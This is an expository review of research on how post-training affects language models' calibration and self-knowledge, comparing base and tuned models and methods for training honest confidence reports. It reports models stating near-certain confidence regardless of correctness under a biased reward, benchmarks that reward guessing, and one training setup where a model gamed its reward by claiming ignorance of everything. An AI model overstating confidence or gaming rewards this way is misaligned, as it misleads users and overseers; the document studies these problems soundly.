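Adjusting the temperature can calibrate a model that has lost some of its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Kadavath and colleagues did not report AUROC, which measures this ability, for the RLHF model, so it is unclear whether the model lost any of it. They also warned that more intensive training might do damage that temperature can't undo.

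*Just Ask for Calibration* found in 2023 that the stated confidence of preference-trained models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. The models may still have had good information about whether their answers were correct that their token probabilities no longer reflected, but better calibration alone doesn't show that stated confidence is better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

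### Base models and their chat versions

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives more recent figures. Before testing the effect of who seems to have given an answer, it compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same six models on MMLU. It also compares the tuned versions with and without the chat template (the markers around each turn). It measures confidence as the probability of the answer's letter.

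| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat | Brier, base → tuned with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.171 → 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.123 → 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.171 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.114 → 0.143 |
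| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.197 → 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.142 → 0.245 |

On average, the tuning added 0.131 to the calibration error and the chat template added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from the new weights.

Gemma 3 4B is an extreme case, because nearly all its confidences must have been close to 100%. A model that is right 58% of the time and gives every answer 100% confidence would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.42, almost exactly what Gemma scored. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but an average over four options could not be this high, so the figures seem to cover only the chosen answer.) Gemma's confidences could still rank answers usefully, with 99.99% for right answers and 99% for wrong ones, for example, but ten equal-width bins would put both in the same bin.

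The Brier scores give a rough idea of how much of the damage is to calibration. The calibration part of a Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is at least as large as the square of the ECE. The squared ECE averages 0.004 for the base models and 0.059 for the tuned models with the chat template. The Brier score rose by 0.079, so calibration loss probably accounts for at least two thirds of the rise. The rest could be more calibration loss or weaker discrimination, and the paper doesn't report an AUROC, which would help to tell them apart.

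Asking the models for their confidence directly gave the same pattern. Between the base models and the tuned models with the chat template, average ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for P(True), from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages, and from 0.34 to 0.50 for phrases. These scores can't be compared with the ones in the table, because here the models rated each of the four options separately. But the base models' percentages and phrases were already poorly calibrated, so preference training can't be the only cause of poor ratings.

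These comparisons also don't show the effect of preference training alone. The label "instruction-tuned" covers everything the developers did after pretraining, and the companies combined imitation learning and reward-based training in different ways.

### Which stage does the damage?

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compares the base model Mistral 7B with two versions of Zephyr that other developers had built from it. One version was trained with supervised fine-tuning only, and the other with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning only were both better calibrated.

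The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, as is done for semantic entropy. They took the share of answers in the largest group, rather than token probability, as the model's confidence, so different wordings of the same answer counted together. Across more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

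*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) made a similar comparison without human preferences, training Qwen3-4B on identical data with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO. For classification tasks, each DPO pair consisted of the correct label and a random wrong one. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse. The DPO objective can therefore harm calibration even when the preference is simply for the right answer, not for confident prose.

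A small example shows why. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, and the rest on an alternative that is right the other 40%. If it gives the first answer a probability of q, its expected loss in ordinary training is

loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is 0.696 at q = 0.7 and 0.673 at q = 0.6, its lowest point. Lowering the confidence to match the accuracy reduces the loss, so pretraining tends to find that correction. Now reward the model with 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one:

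expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward rises with q, the probability of giving the likelier answer, until q = 1. The best policy therefore always gives that answer, and its probability of 100% does not measure how often the answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of the first half, that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its own confidence would reduce its loss. They conjecture that base models come close to this if they can predict the distribution of their answers before they start writing. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict that distribution from math questions alone. The models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. When base models reasoned step by step before answering,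 they became underconfident on math. Their most common answer was usually right but often had only a weak plurality.

This kind of calibration seems to require information about the model, namely what it will answer. But the test did not include an outside predictor, so another model might have forecast the same distribution equally well.

RLHF doesn't usually push probabilities all the way to 100%, because it also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. With reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. For two answers this gives

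new log-odds = old log-odds + (r₁ − r₂)/β

A temperature can undo the effect of training if the last term in this equation is proportional to the old log-odds. For example, if the term is always 1.5 times the old log-odds, training has multiplied the log-odds by 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 reverses this exactly. If the term varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as tone, it disrupts the ranking of questions by confidence. If the reward favors correct answers on questions where the model was unsure, discrimination can improve. Preference training may therefore affect discrimination differently in different models.

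### Preference collapse

If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected their preferences would give the preferred one 70% of the two responses' combined probability. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, point out that preference-trained models tend to favor the more popular response almost exclusively, which they call preference collapse. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

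They tested two repairs on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first applied a single temperature, and the second was a short round of ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with their correct answers. The table gives ECE on new questions from the same three datasets, then on a fourth dataset.

| Model | Before repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning | Before, new dataset | Temperature, new dataset | Fine-tuning, new dataset |
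|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed between two fifths and three fifths of the error on the original datasets, but only about an eighth of it for OLMo on the new dataset. Kadavath and colleagues used a single temperature for three evaluations, and their result therefore looks like a favorable case. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as a widely used fix.

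Fine-tuning brings back the loss that rewards calibration, so its success is consistent with the explanation based on the training objective. After fine-tuning, the models were slightly more accurate, and judges liked their responses about as much as before. The benefits of preference training therefore don't seem to depend on overconfidence.

The evidence that collapse is the cause is weaker. The experiments don't vary the degree of preference collapse to test whether overconfidence changes with it. Xiao, Hou and colleagues also call poor calibration a universal problem of aligned models, but they chose these four models for their notably poor calibration. They mention that the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests. Vicuna is also a doubtful example, because they list it as trained with RLHF but describe its training as fine-tuning on conversations shared by users.

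### Reward models that like confidence

Token probabilities can sharpen without anyone rewarding confident language, but a reward model scores stated confidence as part of the response. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated confidence affects these scores by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of responses from a standard test of reward models. In one comparison, the paired responses were identical except for the number, which was 7 to 10 in one and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the version with the higher number above the other, even for responses that people had rejected.

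This shows that the reward is biased, but not that the bias reaches the trained model. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO in several ways. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so there were no scores for the reward model's bias to affect. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the same biased reward model scored the responses.

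The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning. The confidence columns are accuracy plus ECE. This sum equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is an upper limit on that average otherwise.

| Test | Confidence before PPO | After PPO | After PPO with scores | AUROC before PPO | After PPO | After PPO with scores |
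|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 97% | 98% | 100% | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.505 |
| CommonsenseQA | 93% | 94% | 100% | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| TruthfulQA | 87% | 89% | 99% | 0.551 | 0.544 | 0.525 |
| Professional knowledge | 91% | 91% | 100% | 0.518 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Object counting | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0.521 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 98% | 99% | 100% | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.500 |

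Ordinary PPO raised average confidence, which was already far too high, by about one point. Leng and colleagues write that PPO made both ECE and AUROC worse, but their Llama results are mixed. Across tests with and without written reasoning, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons and AUROC rose in 6. ECE fell mostly because the model became more accurate. On GSM8K with reasoning, ECE dropped from 0.437 to 0.257 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while the calculated confidence stayed at 98% or more.

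When the reward model could see the scores, the effect was much stronger. Llama stated almost 100% confidence on everything, and the little discrimination it had on science questions and CommonsenseQA nearly disappeared. Mistral changed less, with its AUROC falling from 0.588 to 0.544 on science questions and hardly changing on CommonsenseQA. This is the best evidence here that preference training can destroy discrimination in stated confidence, though only when the training rewards the statements themselves. The effect also depends on what the training rewards, since in *LoVeC* (2025), DPO aimed at calibrated confidence made Llama 3 8B less overconfident.

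A model that always writes "10" may still have activations that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, since the reward applies only to the text. Preference training could have produced the circuit that Zhao and colleagues linked to inflated ratings. They found similar components in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering them reduced calibration error on one dataset from 0.647 to 0.068. But these models were all instruction-tuned already, so the results don't show which training stage produced the circuit.

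### Exams with no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues look at the tests that developers try to do well on, most of which give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and an abstention earns none, so a model gets the best expected score by guessing, however unsure it is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score an abstention below a passable answer with made-up details.

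They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

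Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives. They surveyed how benchmarks score answers, but did not train a model under each scoring rule and compare the results. The incentive is clearest when the grade is the training reward, as in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and less direct when developers only use the benchmark to choose between models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes the same view of the wider pipeline, in which training optimizes accuracy and nobody measures the effect on calibration.

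Binary grading also acts on a different part of the process from the other two mechanisms. It lowers the threshold for answering but gives the model no reason to lose the underlying estimate, just as a student who guesses on every exam question can still know which answers are guesses. If developers apply this pressure to different degrees, it could produce model-specific thresholds like those Moran and Whiting found in yes-or-no replies.

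### Does self-knowledge survive?

None of these studies measures self-advantage, so they don't show whether preference training changes how much an estimate reflects one particular model. Kadavath and colleagues ran their crossed test of P(IK) only on base models.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Miao and Ungar found evidence of a gap between a model's activations and its stated confidence in a base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the gap can exist before any preference training. Ferrando and colleagues suggested that later training repurposed a base model's features for known and unknown names. If so, that training could have made self-knowledge easier to express. But if many companies reward the same confident style, their models' stated confidence could become more alike and less informative about each model.

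A direct test would need two families of open models with published versions from each training stage, such as OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with its Tulu versions. At every stage, both models would answer the same questions several times, and researchers would grade the new answers, because training also changes which questions a model gets right. They would then train one predictor on each model's activations to forecast its own success and another to forecast the other model's, using the same graded record for each target. As with Kadavath and colleagues' two 12-billion-parameter models, averaging the two self-advantages cancels any difference in general predictive skill. Researchers would compare this average, measured on the disagreement subset, across the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions.

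The disagreement subset will change between stages, and some questions may reveal more about a model's recall than others. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison on questions that each model gets right at every stage or wrong at every stage. They would also need a control that continues ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses for as long as DPO lasts. Otherwise, a change in s could come from the extra text rather than the preference objective.

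The test would have to be large, because the self-advantages that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions were mostly between 0.015 and 0.035, and preference training might change them by less than that. An AUROC near 0.5, measured on n disagreements with each model right in half of them, has a standard error of about 1/√(3n), or about 0.006 for 10,000 disagreements. If two models disagree on a fifth of factual questions, the test needs 50,000 questions, which is feasible with TriviaQA.

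The same questions could also show whether each model's stated confidence predicts its own successes better than it predicts the other model's. If s stayed the same for the activations but fell for stated confidence, preference training would have kept the information in the activations and changed only how the model expresses it. If both fell, neither temperature scaling nor a better prompt could recover the information.

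## Can a model be trained to report what it in particular knows?

If a model has information about its chances of being right that its stated confidence leaves out, further training might teach it to include that information. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tried this with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model. They sorted arithmetic questions into types by operation, number of digits and number format, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type. They then trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence, using about 10,000 questions that involved addition or subtraction. If GPT-3 got 61% of a type right, the label for every answer of that type was "61%".

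On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the trained GPT-3's confidence had a better Brier score (0.22) than a constant estimate fitted to the training questions (0.34). On multiplication and division, its score was no better than the constant's (0.155 versus 0.153).

Right and wrong answers to the same type of question had the same label, so GPT-3 was learning how often it had been right on each type. To see whether it had learned only simple signs of difficulty, Lin and colleagues fitted a small predictor to the operation, number of digits and format. The small predictor did clearly worse than GPT-3 on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127, where lower is better) and almost as well on questions with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290). GPT-3's scores in this comparison differ from those in the main results.

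Putting fifty examples in GPT-3's prompt worked nearly as well as training it. The researchers took this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had the relevant features, but those features may describe arithmetic rather than GPT-3 itself. A second model trained on the same labels might have learned to predict GPT-3's accuracy just as well.

### What graded answers can teach

Training on graded answers can teach a model which questions are hard for models in general. It can also teach the model its own track record, such as doing badly on long subtractions, or link an internal sign of successful recall to the confidence the model reports. As with P(IK), a good score doesn't show which of these the model learned. Transfer to a new subject is evidence against a memorized track record, but the model could still be judging general difficulty.

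A model can also use a track record without any training. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini, answer 50 questions about common misconceptions and state their confidence. Each model then saw its scored history before every new question. Adding this history to a prompt for step-by-step reasoning lowered average ECE from 0.166 to 0.130, but also lowered AUROC from 0.692 to 0.677. The history made confidence levels more realistic but did not help the models tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

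### Asking a model whether it knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to report whether they know an answer. Each model gets a trivia question twice, in separate conversations, once with a request for the answer and once with the prompt "Do you know the answer to the following question?"

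Simple agreement between the two replies is a poor measure. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its yes or no matched the result 90.7% of the time. It would have matched more often by always saying yes. Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model outputs "yes", and F is the same share for incorrectly answered ones. As before, z(x) is the point below which a share x of the standard bell curve lies. A model with equal H and F scores 0, whatever their value. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, GPT-5.2 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95.

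The training uses an evolution strategy. Each round creates many copies of the model with small random changes to all the weights, and every copy answers both prompts. A copy earns one point for a correct answer and one point for a yes or no that fits the answer. The new weights are

θ_new = θ + (α / N) × Σᵢ sᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the random change in copy i, sᵢ is its score relative to the other copies, N is the number of copies and α sets the step size. The weights thus move toward the copies that scored well. The point for a correct answer prevents a trick. When the researchers rewarded only the fit between the two replies, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything and to say that it didn't know.

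| Model | Accuracy, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% → 42% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% → 51% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% → 61% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% → 56% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% → 56% | 0.20 → 0.89 |

The published rates imply that before training, Qwen2.5 1.5B said yes to 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 58% and 23%. The gain is smaller when measured by the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", whose AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.75. The untrained model's probabilities already contained information that its replies hardly reflected.

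Other training methods helped less. For the same model, supervised training on yes-or-no labels raised d′ to 0.40, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 0.70. A method designed for calibration cut ECE from 0.80 to 0.08 but raised d′ only to 0.43, so most of its benefit came from adjusting the level of confidence.

Park and colleagues took more care than most to rule out other explanations. Their measure, d′, removes a general tendency to say yes. To check that the models hadn't just adapted to one prompt, they also used a single prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer. With that prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's choice to answer or abstain matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. The training also transferred to three other sets of factual questions, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's d′ rose from 0.19–0.39 to 0.66–1.12.

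Transfer to other languages was weaker. In Chinese, d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29, but the trained model answered 6% of the questions correctly, and the published figures imply that it reported knowing the answers to roughly 97%.

The main gap is that d′ does not control for how hard questions are in general. In the hypothetical test of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, an estimator that outputs yes for every easy question and no for every hard one has an H of 45/60 and an F of 5/40. Its d′ is 1.82, well above any score in the study, although it uses no information that distinguishes model A from model B. An AUROC of 0.75 is also no better than the 0.76 to 0.85 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' assessors, trained on trivia, scored for other models. Without a second model predicting the same answers, the gains on trivia don't show that the training taught self-knowledge.

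### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use reinforcement learning to train a model to state a number. The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses its uncertainty and gives a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

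p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when the stated confidence, q, equals the chance of being right, p, so honest reporting gives the highest expected reward. If p is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.20 for stating 100%. The expected reward for honest reporting, p², also rises with p, so a model can't increase its reward by deliberately choosing a wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

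Some other penalties for poor confidence estimates would encourage a model to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, even if the model correctly reports 30% confidence. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence.

The best q depends on what information the model uses. A model that can only tell easy questions from hard ones does best by reporting its success rate at each level. Averaged over a test, the reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. Model A from the hypothetical test, with 60% accuracy, would earn the following:

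| Confidence that A states | Brier score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 60% every time | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Based on difficulty only | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| From the finer estimator | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Always 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0 | 0.60 |

A could gain 0.40 over always claiming certainty, and 0.25 of that is available from question difficulty alone. The information that distinguishes A from B adds only another 0.03. Self-knowledge therefore increases the reward, but a model can get much of the reward without it.

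Damani and colleagues tested the method on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They left both paragraphs in the prompt for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. Any capable reader can see whether the necessary facts are there, so the prompt itself gives a strong cue about whether an answer is likely to be correct, regardless of which model answers.

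A model rewarded only for correct answers had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The confidence reward brought these to 0.03 and 0.69, with almost the same accuracy (62% against 63%). But a separate classifier, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to grade the first model's answers, did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.66.

The gap was wider on six other datasets, where the model trained to state its confidence averaged 0.68 and the classifier 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from using the same network to answer and to rate the answer. That would link the model's internal state to its report, but the gap could also arise because the model wrote an analysis before its rating, or because the classifier judged a different model's answers. On math problems the classifier was better, with 0.78 against 0.67, until the researchers added a short round of imitation learning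 before the reinforcement learning. A fairer test would train a different model with the same reward to reason about the first model's answers and rate them.

### Learning from repeated attempts

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained models to state the kind of success rate that P(IK) predicts. They sampled ten solutions to each school math problem and used the share that were correct as the label. Llama 3.2 3B's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 on new problems of the same kind, from 0.50 to 0.63 on harder math, and from 0.54 to 0.73 on science questions. When its confidence was low, the model also began to write longer solutions and check its work, although the training labels covered only confidence.

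A lower calibration error can mean little, because training with random labels also produces one. In a control by Jang and colleagues, such training reduced ECE from 0.21 to about 0.11, compared with 0.06 for the properly trained model. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore did not require labels that matched the questions. They do not report an AUROC for this control.

Cacioli preregistered a similar experiment, hoping to distill the agreement among Gemma 3 4B's own samples into its stated confidence. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target from 5% to 95% according to how many were correct. He planned to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers.

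This made the model slightly worse. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the questions that Gemma usually got wrong, so almost every remaining target was near 95%, and the model learned to write a high number every time.

Cacioli then dropped the filter, a change he had not preregistered, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now wrote 5% for about half its answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for the other half, of which 77% were right. Training with the same targets in shuffled order left AUROC at 0.501, so the gain came from the match between questions and targets. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. On MMLU, which was not used in training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

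The word "agreement" is misleading here, because counting correct samples requires an answer key. Cacioli reports that this count separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.999, but the count directly measures Gemma's success and isn't available to Gemma when it answers. The shuffled control can't show whether Gemma learned from targets based on this count which questions are hard for most models. Targets based only on how often the ten answers match would need no key. They would train the model to report how consistently it gives an answer, although a model can consistently give a wrong answer.

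### Predicting one's own behavior

Some researchers have trained models to predict what they will do rather than whether they will be right. In 2024, *Looking Inward* asked models about properties of their own responses to a prompt. Before training, most models' predictions fit their own behavior no better than they fit other models' behavior. Llama 70B and GPT-4o were exceptions, but only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and it did so narrowly. After training on its own behavior, a model predicted that behavior better than a second model trained on the same data did. The paper took this as evidence of privileged access.

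Later critics questioned the comparison because one model may simply find the data easier to learn than the other does. *Strangers to Themselves* adds that a comparison model trained on a limited number of examples is a weaker control than the average behavior of other models.

The same study repeated this kind of training on four models. Accuracy at predicting properties of their own next response, such as the second word, rose from 46% to 74% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34% to 70% for Qwen3-30B. But the training hardly helped the models forecast how often they would behave in certain ways across many situations. When Llama made such forecasts from a description, the correlation between its forecasts and its behavior rose from 0.18 to 0.19.

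The researchers hypothesize that the reason is that a model's activations already contain information about its response when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to a report. No single prompt produces activations that represent a rate across many situations. If this hypothesis is right, confidence in a single answer is a promising target for training, because signs of successful recall could be present while the model reads the question.

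*Strangers to Themselves* also trained four models on records of their own bias toward answering "yes", measured by how much more often a model endorses something when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". The researchers chose this bias because it differs between models. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

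But the training also changed the bias, so a model could describe how it behaved before training. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior. The paper says that Llama 3.3 70B, whose behavior changed most, also partly described its old behavior. But the correlations in the paper's table, 0.74 with the old behavior and 0.93 with the new, suggest the opposite.

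Training can also make a model easier for outsiders to predict. On a test of discrimination against demographic groups, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22 after training. The correlation between Llama's behavior and the average behavior of other models also rose, by 0.13, so more than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge may have come from Llama becoming more typical.

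Training a model to report its confidence raises the same problem, because it changes which questions the model gets right. In Park and colleagues' study, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose by more than 15 points. Researchers therefore have to grade the trained model's new answers and give any outside predictor those grades.

### Changing the model but not the question

Adding a fact to a model is a better test because it changes the model's stored knowledge while the question stays the same. If the model's confidence then rises only on the questions it has learned to answer, the question alone can't explain the change.

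Park and colleagues came close to this with Qwen2.5 1.5B and FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They taught the model half of the questions and answers, then applied their self-report training on ordinary trivia only, so the model never practiced saying whether it knew the invented facts.

| Stage | Accuracy | Replies that fit the result | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 76.2% | 0.23 |
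| After learning the invented facts | 51.6% | 53.9% | 0.20 |
| After self-report training on trivia | 51.1% | 49.0% | 0.65 |

Learning the facts did not make the model's yes-or-no answers more informative. Park and colleagues conclude from the rise to 0.65 that their subsequent training linked the model's self-reports to its new knowledge. This would be strong evidence that the self-reports carry information about the model itself, since neither a question's general difficulty nor a record of trivia answers shows which invented facts the model has learned.

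The other columns undermine that conclusion. The final model got 48.9% of the questions wrong, and its replies matched whether it had answered correctly 49.0% of the time, about what it would score by always saying no. The published figures fit a d′ of 0.65 only if the model said yes to fewer than 1 in 500 of the questions it answered correctly, and to an even smaller share of the others. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the model denied knowing nearly everything it had just learned, and the d′ depends on a few yes replies. The trivia training may have taught it to say no to unfamiliar names, the kind of shortcut this test was supposed to rule out. The probabilities behind the replies might still separate known facts from unknown ones, but the study does not report their AUROC for this test.

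A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of one model and divide a set of invented facts at random into halves X and Y. Copy A would learn X, copy B would learn Y, and both would state their confidence on every question. If c is average confidence, the quantity to measure is

effect = ½ × {[c_A(X) − c_B(X)] + [c_B(Y) − c_A(Y)]}

An estimate based only on the question is the same for both copies, so the effect is zero. If training makes one copy more confident about everything, the increase is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Random assignment also makes a track record useless, because a copy's grades on some questions don't indicate which of the other facts it has learned.

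A copy might be more confident on the questions it was taught only because the names in them are familiar, even if it cannot recall the answers. To rule this out, both copies should train on text that mentions all the invented people and events equally often, but each copy's text should include the tested facts only for its own half. Because the names would then be equally familiar to both copies, a positive effect would show that confidence depends on the stored facts.

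Removing a fact would test the same thing in reverse. If a model forgot the capital of Burkina Faso but still recognized the country, its confidence should fall if it was based on recall and stay high if it was based on the familiar name. This is harder to do well, because training a model to forget may only teach it to withhold the answer or say it doesn't know. Either could lower its stated confidence while the fact remained in the network.
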